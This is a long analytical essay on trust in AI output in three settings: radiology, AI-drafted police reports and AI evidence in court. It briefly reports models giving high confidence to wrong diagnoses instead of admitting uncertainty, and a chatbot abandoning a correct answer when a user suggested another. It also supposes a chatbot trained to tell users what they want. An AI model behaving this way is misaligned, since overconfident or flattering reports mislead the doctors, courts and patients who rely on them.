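*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five general models and eight doctors could name the most specific diagnosis for each of 50 difficult scans. Qualified radiologists scored 83 percent and trainees 45 percent. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1 percent. A newer Google model soon scored 51 percent, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, an update from the same group.

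The group's second test, in 2026, had 200 cases and 16 models, and also measured whether the models reported lower confidence when they were more likely to be wrong. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 4 or answered "I don't know". A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Those trained specifically for medicine were among the worst at this, seldom declining a case although many of their diagnoses were wrong, and they gave high confidence ratings to most of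 the wrong ones.

A doctor can't apply these error rates to ordinary scans, because the researchers chose hard cases. Each of the original 50 cases also had a definite diagnosis to find, so the scores don't measure how often a model would report a lesion on a healthy person's scan. In screening, that rate mostly determines whether a doctor should believe the model when it reports a lesion.

A model can also inspect a scan thoroughly and still misread it. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5 examining a CT scan in several planes and measuring the density of suspicious regions. It was right about five of six possible findings but ruled out a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up through the diaphragm) that the reference answers listed. The researchers think the model probably failed to recognise the hernia, since it had clearly opened and displayed the scan. They add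 that the reference answer, which came from a written report, might be wrong. The model's transcript would support its claim to have examined the scan, but would not help a doctor decide whether the patient had a hernia.

### Errors in drafted reports

Hospitals can also use a model to draft the whole report. For chest X-rays, the most common scan in this research, the drafts can be nearly as good as radiologists' own reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study in which readers rated both kinds of report.

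| | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| False-positive findings | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Missed findings | 18.5% | 17.8% |

The radiologists' figures matter as much as the AI's. Someone who rejects AI drafts because 18.5 percent contain a missed finding should worry nearly as much about human reports.

The gap was wider for liver MRI. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), two radiologists judged 40 AI reports and 60 human ones against the scans without knowing which were which. They accepted 75 and 70 percent of the AI reports, and 95 and 100 percent of the human ones. In one failure, the scan did show something unusual, but it was only tissue changed by earlier treatment, and the system reported it as two active lesions.

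Experts may disagree about how serious an error is. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists sorted AI-generated chest X-ray reports by risk and chose the same category only 55 percent of the time. A published error rate may therefore depend heavily on who did the rating.

The errors also differ in how easily a reader can find them. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) lists invented structures, misread diseases, wrong sides or measurements, and omissions. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* warns that reporting a collapsed lung on the wrong side could lead a doctor to treat the wrong half of the chest. A radiologist who checks the reported location has a good chance of noticing an invented lesion or a wrong side. If the AI's draft omits a nodule, she has no location to check, so she finds it only if she reads the whole scan as though there were no draft.

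AI drafts that contain errors can still improve the final report. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images, in which radiologists who drafted reports with Aidoc's First Read made significantly fewer major errors. This evidence covers one commercial product, used by radiologists who still checked its drafts.

### Whether clinicians notice wrong findings

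A human check adds little if the human defers to the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. In the clearest, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, before the fall | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
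|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop may be smaller in a working hospital, because no patient's treatment depended on these ratings and real detectors make far fewer mistakes. But even the most experienced radiologists, whom a hospital would most want as a safeguard, got more than half of these cases wrong.

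An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The readers seem to have treated the lack of a prompt as evidence that there was nothing to see. It is evidence of that, but in these cases they would have done better to keep looking.

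Training and a general wariness of machines don't seem to be enough to protect physicians from an AI's mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI, so in that experiment it made little difference whether they regarded the source as a speaker or an instrument.

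A clinician's review improves the reliability of an AI's alarms much less if she defers to the AI. In the screening example, 90 of the 585 alarms are right. Suppose a clinician who judges each scan independently dismisses 80 percent of the false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the true ones. She passes on 81 true alarms and 99 false ones, so 45 percent of those she passes on are right. If she instead defers so much that she keeps every true alarm but dismisses only 20 percent of the false ones, she passes on 90 true alarms and 396 false ones. Only 19 percent of these are right, hardly better than the 15 percent without her review. A patient who hears that "a doctor confirmed the finding" can't tell whether the doctor judged the scan independently or deferred to the AI.

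The MASAI radiologists dismissed most of the highest-risk flags, so they did not defer like this. They read each case before turning on the AI's marks, and they worked with a real system whose flagged patients they could follow up. Either might explain the difference, but the trial didn't test which procedure keeps readers independent.

Doctors can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. In a trial with 50 physicians and written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would make this problem worse. They need a way to distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and it's easier to check a marked spot on a mammogram than a whole diagnosis.

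Doctors face other pressures to defer to AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI system may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Doctors may also lose skill once they use AI routinely. Sánchez cites a Polish study in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies without AI before it came into routine use, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI afterwards. The study only compared two three-month periods, so something else may have changed between them.

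### Where a good record stops applying

MASAI gives a woman in the Swedish programme good reason to accept AI-supported reading. Her doctor can rely on it without understanding how Transpara works, much as a driver relies on a fuel gauge that other people have tested. But the evidence covers only Transpara version 1.7.0, used with scanners from one maker on women aged 40 to 80, in a programme that recalls few women and divides the work between software and radiologists in a specified way.

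AI may help less when the work is divided differently. Hernström and colleagues compare their 29 percent increase in cancers found with increases of only 4 to 5 percent in two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, that used AI in other ways. They suggest that different software may also have contributed to the gap. Non-randomised studies described in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* found increases of 17 and 18 percent. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so clinics normally have no second reading to eliminate and can't expect the Swedish reduction in workload. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, nevertheless cites the 44.2 percent reduction to American clinics in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*.

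Updates change the device itself. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7 with version 2.1 on the same cancers. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 percent, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for the older version). This update looks like an improvement, but a hospital couldn't have learned that from the trial of the older version or from the model's approval for sale in the United States and Europe, which doesn't show how two versions differ on the same patients.

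A change of hospital can matter even more. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had a sensitivity of 33 percent and a specificity of 83 percent. Its alerts therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 2, and 88 percent of them were false. The doctors who used it had not noticed, and it's hard to see how they could have, because each saw one alert at a time and, as the screening example shows, even a good detector produces long runs of false alarms when a disease is rare.

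General models make the problem of transfer harder because they accept so many tasks. The systematic review describes a chest X-ray system whose reports were at least as good as clinicians' in 77.7 percent of cases from one collection and 56.1 percent from another. If results vary that much within one task, success with chest X-rays is weak evidence about liver MRI. A benchmark score is even weaker evidence, because a text-only model could outscore radiologists on chest X-ray questions without seeing any X-rays.

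Evidence can support relying on a detector without a human check if researchers tested it that way. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, no specialist reviewed the results of an autonomous system for detecting eye disease at the point of care. The system reached 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity, which met targets agreed in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration. In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't support using Transpara without a human check, even though it was more than a hundred times larger.

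Britain is supplementing the Swedish result with its own trial, EDITH, which is designed to test whether software can replace the second mammogram reader. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) puts the trial's size at 700,000 women across 30 sites. EDITH was about to begin recruiting in November 2026, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix*.

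A single hospital can't run a trial of that size for each update, but it can ask the maker which version, scanners and patients the published figures come from. MASAI's report gives all three, though it has no data on race or ethnicity because Swedish clinics don't routinely record them. The hospital can also run the new version on old mammograms from its own patients, whose later diagnoses it already knows. This would show whether the program still gives high scores to the women who had cancer, but not whether the hospital's radiologists would notice a cancer that the program scored low.

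## A police report drafted by AI from a body-camera recording

Just as a radiologist can check an AI draft against the scan, a police officer can check an AI draft of her report against the recording. She also remembers the incident, whereas the prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges who later use the report were not there. The ACLU (2024) points out that the police report is often the only official account of what happened.

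The best-known program for drafting these reports is Draft One. Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, launched it in April 2024. In *AI Writes the Police Report*, rawveg cites Axon figures that put Draft One's use at about 600 police departments and 600,000 reports.

### From the recording to the signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process.

1. When the officer stops recording, the audio uploads and speech-recognition software transcribes it.
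2. The officer enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether she made an arrest. She can type or dictate further details.
3. A language model turns the transcript and these details into a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words, by default in the first person.
4. The officer edits the draft, types her name under a statement vouching for it, and submits it or copies it into the department's records.

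Draft One leaves out whatever the officer saw but nobody mentioned. It doesn't use the video, and Axon warns that a draft "cannot include information that was not spoken aloud". An Axon product manager told ASIS International that audio gives a more complete account of most incidents, because officers usually arrive after a crime and talk to victims and witnesses. That is plausible for a burglary, but less so for a traffic stop in which the main question is where the driver put his hands. A rival program, Code Four, also uses video, but video can't record the smell of alcohol on a driver's breath, as a Wyoming police chief pointed out in remarks that appear in SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026).

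Axon's remedy is to have officers describe aloud what they observe, repeat what people tell them and translate foreign speech into English. This adds information to the transcript, but it is the officer's version of events. If an officer shouts "Stop resisting" at a man who is lying still, the transcript includes her words but not the fact that he is lying still.

The model can then add things that nobody said. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives the example of someone who says "yeah" to show that he is listening. A draft might present this as agreement or even a confession. Axon's product manager told Police Magazine that "the creativity is turned down to zero", which presumably refers to a setting that makes the model always choose the most probable next word. This setting makes drafts more consistent, but the most probable word can still be false.

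When the audio lacks a necessary detail, the model sometimes leaves a bracketed gap, and the officer can't submit the report until she has dealt with it. This is a good safeguard against omissions that the model marks, but it doesn't help if the model writes that a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he reached "toward" it.

### The frog in Heber City

In December 2025, FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that an AI-drafted police report described a Heber City officer turning into a frog. A police sergeant explained that the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. A model that receives film dialogue in a transcript may have no sign that it came from a television.

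It is less certain that this happened in Heber City. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) describes the city's police chief, Parker Sever, telling the city council a very similar story in late October, before the department's own trial began. In Sever's version, the draft came from the police in West Jordan, where his son-in-law works. The film was *Harry Potter*, and the story also included a magic book that began granting wishes. According to KSL's *AI revolution*, West Jordan was trying out AI for its police reports. Both departments may have received a draft that mentioned a frog, or a single story may have changed as officers retold it.

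It is also unclear which program was responsible. WDBO names Draft One, while FOX 13 says that Heber City was testing both Draft One and Code Four and doesn't say which produced the draft with the frog. The original draft could settle this, but none of these outlets reproduces it, and Draft One did not keep drafts at the time.

The frog error was harmless because nobody would believe it. The same fault could produce a believable error, for instance if a character in a television drama said "I hit him" and the draft attributed the words to a suspect.

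### Accuracy and time saved

Officers who use these programs often praise them. A sergeant in Oklahoma City told the Associated Press (Fortune, 2024) that his AI draft was "100% accurate" and better than he could have written. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), Sever says the AI's reports are better than his officers' earlier ones.

A blind comparison gave the opposite result. SmarterArticles describes a May 2026 study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, in which 92 experienced police supervisors assessed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports significantly less accurate, a difference equivalent to moving a report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Those reports also used longer words and were harder to read. The accuracy results are ratings rather than counts of errors, and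 20 reports is a small sample. But approving reports is part of a supervisor's job, and these supervisors were no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted ones, so a supervisor who wanted to check such reports more carefully would need them to be labeled.

Estimates of the time saved vary widely. Sever says a report that used to take an hour now takes about ten minutes, and Criminal Legal News cites a 67 percent reduction in Fort Collins, Colorado. Axon's total of 300,000 hours comes from customer surveys. But according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025), police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it because they found it didn't save time. Adams studied time stamps from Manchester, New Hampshire, and found that officers finished reports no faster with the program.

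Part of the explanation may be how carefully officers check the drafts. Draft One has an optional setting that inserts obvious errors, such as a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. Six sheriff's deputies in Summit County, Utah, tried the program for 90 days. Their office considered this setting essential, but it reduced the time savings so much that the office didn't buy the program. Heber City left the setting off during its trial, and Sever hadn't known that it existed. Officers elsewhere may therefore have saved some of their time by reading the drafts less carefully than they should have.

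An officer can find a squirrel without remembering the incident. Another optional setting makes officers change at least 10 to 40 percent of the words, but moving words around counts as a change. The program can also show the transcript beside the draft, but this won't expose errors in the transcript itself. If both include lines from a film, they will match. To find such errors, the officer has to go back to the recording. According to Axon's guide, newly created user roles can generate drafts but can't open recordings until an administrator allows it.

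### The missing first drafts

Measuring how much officers correct requires comparing the drafts with the final reports. An EFF investigation of Draft One in July 2025 found that this was impossible, because the draft disappeared once the officer had copied it and closed the window. An Axon manager had said at a public discussion that this was deliberate, since "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The program did log who had requested a draft and who had signed for one, but police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list of their AI-assisted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, though, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for.

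One of Axon's directors defended the design by comparing Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report she types. EFF answers that the officer writes every version in a word processor, while a Draft One report combines her work with the AI's. EFF's argument is better, because a reader who finds a false sentence needs to know whether the officer wrote it or only failed to remove it. Axon also told Ars Technica (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*) that officers "remain fully responsible for the content", as they are for any other report. But EFF points out that an officer who has lied in a report could blame the AI, and without the first draft it would be hard to prove her wrong.

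Axon has since changed the product in response to new laws. According to its guide, a feature announced for December 2025 lets American departments keep the original draft. The feature is off by default, and it does not save the versions between the original draft and the final report.

### What Utah and California require

Utah was the first state to regulate police reports written with AI. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, has been in force since 7 May 2025. It requires a report that AI wrote in whole or in part to contain a disclaimer, and the report's author must certify that she has read it and reviewed it for accuracy. The law doesn't require anyone to keep the AI's draft.

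California's SB 524 goes further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Police1. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires reports to name each AI program used and to state prominently that AI wrote all or part of them. The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". Her department must keep the first draft for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from. Police organisations objected to the administrative burden, but Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* quotes Axon as saying it is committed to complying.

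| What can go wrong | Duty that addresses it | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers don't know that AI was involved | Disclosure | Yes | Yes |
| The officer submits a draft she hasn't checked | Signed statement or certification | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can tell what the officer changed | Keeping the first draft | No | Yes |
| Nobody can tell which recording the AI used | Audit trail | No | Yes |
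| The draft changes what the officer remembers | None | No | No |

Keeping the first draft doesn't always show who supplied a detail. Draft One works the officer's typed or dictated details into that draft without storing them separately, so if the draft says that a suspect reached into his waistband, the phrase may have come from the model or from the officer. The draft also can't show whether the phrase is true. Someone has to watch the recording to check, and SB 524 requires departments to identify the footage but not to keep it.

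The Utah Senate voted 28 to 0 for SB 205, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The bill would have made police departments publish which safeguards they require, leave off or let officers bypass, so Heber City's residents could have learned that the squirrel safeguard was missing. It died in the House on 6 March, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

By EFF's count, only Utah and California passed such laws in 2025. According to SmarterArticles, Wyoming had none in August 2026, when three of its police departments were testing AI. Prosecutors can also set their own rules. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, prosecutors have refused to accept any narrative written with AI.

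### What the officer vouches for

On the assurance view, somebody has to take responsibility for the report's contents. A model can't, so both laws assign that responsibility to the officer. California's law adds that an AI draft is not "an officer's statement", which fits the assurance view well because nobody has vouched for the draft until the officer signs it. This doesn't settle whether a court should admit the report.

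An officer's signature gives the same assurance whether she or a model chose the words, just as a manager is equally responsible for a letter she signs whether she or an assistant drafted it. What the signature covers depends on the wording of the statement she signs. In Utah, the officer certifies that she reviewed the report for accuracy. In California, she verifies that the facts are true. In Axon's default statement, she says that she believes the report to be "an accurate representation of my recollection" and is willing to testify to its accuracy.

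The AI draft of the Oklahoma City sergeant's report included another officer's remark about the colour of the suspects' car, which the sergeant didn't remember hearing. He could honestly certify that he had reviewed this sentence. After replaying the recording, he could also verify that his colleague had made the remark, though not that the car was that colour. But he couldn't honestly say that the sentence matched his recollection.

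Reading an AI's draft might change what an officer remembers. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told The Park Record that people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations into their own memories. He fears that officers could end up testifying to the AI's observations instead of their own. Ferguson wasn't citing an experiment with Draft One, but the risk is plausible, since an officer at the end of a shift may read a fluent first-person account before she has written anything down. If the draft has influenced her memory, then her memory is not a fully independent check on the draft.

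Suppose a department's drafts contain 1,000 statements about what people did, 100 of them false. Officers with independent memories delete 80 of the false ones and keep everything else, so 20 of the remaining 920 are false, or about 2 percent. Officers whose memories the drafts have shaped delete only 10 of the false ones, so 90 of the remaining 990 are false, or about 9 percent. Officers in both groups sign the same statement, and all of them may be sincere.

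A defender of the assurance view could say that the second group's assurances are defective because these officers are no longer in a position to give them. That seems right, but it means that a judge's reason to believe a report depends on how the officer formed her belief, which the signature doesn't reveal. The signature does supply the responsibility that the model lacks, since the judge can question the officer and the department can discipline her. It may also make officers more careful, but it can't restore an officer's memory once the draft has replaced it.

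Departments could reduce the problem by having officers record a short account from memory before they see the draft, and by keeping that account. Draft One already lets officers add details at that stage, so the main change would be to keep them. Defence lawyers could then see what an officer remembered unaided and which details first appeared in the draft. However, recording the account would take up some of the time the program is meant to save.

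## AI output offered as evidence in court

If an officer signs a police report that an AI drafted, a lawyer can question her about what she remembers. Questioning her is much less useful if she testifies that a chatbot identified the suspect in a video, because she may not know how the chatbot reached its answer.

US federal courts already have strict requirements for experts who rely on AI. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that her testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. If she used an AI system, the party must also show that the system is reliable. A lay witness, who testifies without claiming expertise, doesn't have to meet Rule 702.

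Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) describes two ways AI output can reach a jury without this scrutiny. A party can call somebody who only "pressed the button", such as a technician who ran a facial recognition program, or the party can submit the output directly, with a certificate that it came from the system. The other side can dispute that the output is authentic, but the standard for authenticity is low, and authentic output can still be wrong.

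Lawyers disagree about whether anyone is using this gap. The Department of Justice told the committee that the problem had not yet appeared in court. A witness statement for a January hearing, published by U.S. Courts (2026), reported that a search of case law found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that it is happening now, especially in criminal cases, and a federal defender from Idaho told the committee that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. Both sides could be right, because a search of case law finds only written rulings, and judges seldom write one about evidence that nobody challenged. The search also covered only generative AI, so it left out most facial recognition and programs that pick out a suspect's key contacts from the data on a phone.

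### Rule 707 as published in 2025

In response, the committee proposed a new rule, Rule 707, and published it for comment in August 2025. The rule would cover "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The committee's example, cited by the law firm Proskauer, is an AI diagnostic report which concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. A party offering such evidence would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

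Of the 59 written comments, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers was among the supporters, arguing that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. According to Proskauer, the American Association for Justice warned that the rule could apply to location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others found the exception for simple instruments vague, or worried that only wealthy litigants could afford the experts they would need.

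A more surprising objection came from Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which argued that the rule would let in more bad evidence because it would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable AI output. The worry is that lawyers will take a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert as permission to do without one. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, answered that "the status quo already allows this". Roth is right that the rule would add a condition where there are now hardly any, but it might still tempt some lawyers who now call an expert out of caution to stop doing so.

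### The redraft and the delay

In May 2026 the committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to establish that the output was reliable, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred a middle version, in which the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low rate of error. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond.

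The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", as defined in a 2020 statute. It drops the exception for simple instruments and instead exempts facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps. The Department of Justice, which would prefer to have no Rule 707 at all, still objected because courts might disagree about which technologies qualify and because many familiar tools combine AI with other software.

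A draft note to judges lists factors to consider, including whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. But the judge may still admit it if an expert describes how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. Without this exception, the rule would exclude nearly everything a language model produces.

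The committee held off publishing the redraft for comment so that it could first discuss it with technologists and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting, which PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* announced for 15 October 2026. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the project continues, any version was more than three years from taking effect as of May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), so federal judges will not have Rule 707 until at least the middle of 2029.

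### Counting AI statements as hearsay

The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said outside court to prove that it is true. A police officer can't testify that a neighbour told her the defendant did it, but no rule squarely prevents her from testifying that ChatGPT told her so. In *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution* (abstract in Solum, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes closing this gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. These statements would then be inadmissible unless they came under one of the hearsay exceptions, which already help judges identify the out-of-court statements worth hearing.

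The committee considered the hearsay rule and thought it probably didn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This isn't a very good reason, because a neighbour whose statement is repeated in court isn't there to answer questions either, and that is why the rule keeps her statement out. But keeping it out gives the prosecutor a reason to call her as a witness, and then the jury hears her evidence in a better form. A chatbot can't be called as a witness, so if the rule applied to its output, the jury would never hear the evidence unless an exception applied.

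Roth's "Machine Testimony", a 2017 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, compared human and machine sources. Lawyers distrust hearsay because the absent speaker may have lied, spoken unclearly, misperceived or misremembered, and the jury can't find out. Roth argued that machines carry parallel "black box dangers" because they can be false by design, inarticulate or analytically unsound. A chatbot that reports a "match" might have been trained to give users the answer they seem to want. The word might mean anything from a vague resemblance to near certainty, or the chatbot might have misread a blurred face. Roth nevertheless criticised attempts to force machine evidence into existing categories, including hearsay, and proposed safeguards designed for machines, such as access before trial.

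Several hearsay exceptions fit AI poorly because they rest on facts about people. Courts admit a description that someone gave while watching an event, because the speaker had no time to forget or make something up. They may admit a statement that could have sent the speaker to prison, because people rarely say such things unless they are true. A chatbot can take only seconds to describe a video it never received, and it cannot be imprisoned, so neither reason applies to it.

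The rule for employees' statements fits AI agents better. A party generally can't use the hearsay rule to keep out its own employees' statements about their work. If courts treated a company's AI agent the same way, a customer suing over faulty software could quote the agent's report that the tests had passed. That seems fair, since the company chose to use the agent and is in court to answer for it.

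### The officer and the chatbot

Suppose an officer gives a chatbot security footage of a robbery and a photograph of a man called Reed. She asks whether Reed is the robber, and the chatbot answers yes. At the trial she tells the jury that the chatbot identified him.

The lawyers would first argue about whether Rule 707 applies. Courts often let a lay witness who knows a defendant well identify him in a video, so the prosecutor could say that the chatbot's identification doesn't need an expert either. The defence has the better argument, because the chatbot has no prior familiarity with Reed, and comparing an unfamiliar face with a photograph is a forensic examiner's job. The committee also used facial recognition as an example of the gap it wanted to close.

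If the rule applies, the officer can't satisfy it. The prosecutor needs someone who can tell the judge how often this version of the chatbot, working from footage of this quality, identifies the right man and how often it identifies the wrong one. A high score on a general test of image understanding would not establish those rates. If nobody has measured them, the judge should exclude the identification.

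Under Bellin's proposal, the chatbot's answer is hearsay, so the prosecutor has to show that the rule against hearsay doesn't exclude it. The rule makes an allowance for a witness's earlier identification of a suspect, but only if that witness testifies and the defence can cross-examine her about it. That leaves the residual exception, for statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. To show that this chatbot's answer is trustworthy, the prosecutor would need much the same tests as under Rule 707. The exception also requires the statement to be more probative than any other evidence the prosecutor could reasonably get, so if a shop assistant saw the robber's face, the prosecutor should call her instead.

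The two approaches would probably give the same result for Reed, and they share a weakness. A prosecutor might ask the officer why she went to Reed's house, and offer her answer ("the chatbot named him") only to explain the investigation. The answer would then be neither hearsay nor expert opinion, but jurors may well treat it as an identification. The judge would have to exclude it as unfairly prejudicial.

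Reed also has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert violated this right by telling the jury what an absent analyst had stated for use in the prosecution. Reed's lawyer would like to make the same argument about the chatbot, but widening the hearsay rule wouldn't make a chatbot a "witness" under the Constitution. Roth's 2017 article argued that machine sources can be witnesses in this sense.

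The approaches differ much more over ordinary observations. Suppose a company is sued for leaking a password, and a manager testifies that an AI agent reported reading all forty files and finding no password. A person who said that would be giving factual testimony, not expert opinion, so Rule 707 seems not to apply. The same is true of an AI's report that "the light was green." Bellin's rule would cover both reports, because it depends on who or what made the statement, not on whether the subject requires an expert.

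This is a considerable advantage, since many of the things AI systems report are things anyone who can see could report. However, extending the hearsay rule to AI would bring back the problem with the term "machine-generated". Judges would have to decide which outputs are statements by AI, and a broad answer could make a car's speed log hearsay.

The two models correspond roughly to the philosophers' choice between treating an AI as an instrument and treating it as a speaker, but neither presumes that an AI's report is reliable. Rule 707 requires proof that the source is reliable. The hearsay rule excludes even human statements by default when the speaker isn't in court, which is much stricter than anything philosophers require for believing a passer-by.

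### Ontario and the wording of the prompt

Ontario is drafting rules for its civil courts that focus more on what the user asked. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported on 3 November that the drafting committee had sent a heavily amended version to the province's attorney general and that revised text was expected that month. The description here follows a summary by Justice Peter Lauwers, the committee's chair.

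When a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the judge may require it to identify the system, training data, inputs and prompts, and to show that the output is valid and reliable. The wording of a prompt can materially change the answer, as in Lauwers's example of asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, or asking it to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. But prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy and may be privileged, so the draft gives the other side no automatic right to see them. A party can keep its prompts secret, but the judge may then exclude the evidence.

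If the court discovers that a party hid its use of AI, the draft presumes that the material is inadmissible. Rule 707 has no such presumption because it applies only to evidence that a party admits came from AI. The American committee is considering deepfakes separately.

The Ontario approach to prompts is sensible, because anyone judging the answer to a leading question like "Is Reed the robber?" needs to know that the officer asked it. The discretion it allows is harder to defend when the prompt is the only thing to examine. A party with an embarrassing prompt has a strong incentive to call it privileged, and a judge who hasn't seen the prompt can't easily tell how much it distorted the answer.

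### What could replace cross-examination

Literally cross-examining a chatbot would be nearly worthless. In the study of live video for blind users, ChatGPT abandoned a correct reading of a spray bottle when the user suggested a different one. A defence lawyer could probably get a chatbot to withdraw its identification of Reed, and a prosecutor could then get it to restore the identification.

But a lawyer can learn most of what cross-examination is meant to reveal by testing the system.

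| Question for an eyewitness | Test for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Did you have a clear view? | Check the log to see whether the video arrived, and at what resolution |
| Did someone suggest his name to you? | Obtain the prompt, then repeat the request with neutral wording |
| Could it have been another man? | Make the same request with footage of other men |
| Have you ever said anything different? | Repeat the request many times and disclose every answer |

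One advantage over questioning a person is that a tester can start the chatbot afresh for each request and change only the name. Once someone has suggested Reed's name to an eyewitness, nobody can find out what she would have said without it.

Repeated runs are the easiest of these tests and the least informative, because they expose only random errors. Changing the inputs reveals more. Suppose testers use the officer's wording with Reed's photograph and footage of 50 other men, and the chatbot outputs "yes" for 30 of them. In further tests, it outputs "yes" for 95 percent of pairs that show the same man. The likelihood ratio of its answer is then 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, so the identification is hardly evidence. With neutral wording, it might output "yes" for 80 percent of the true pairs and for only one of the 50 other men. That gives a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.02, or 40, which is strong evidence.

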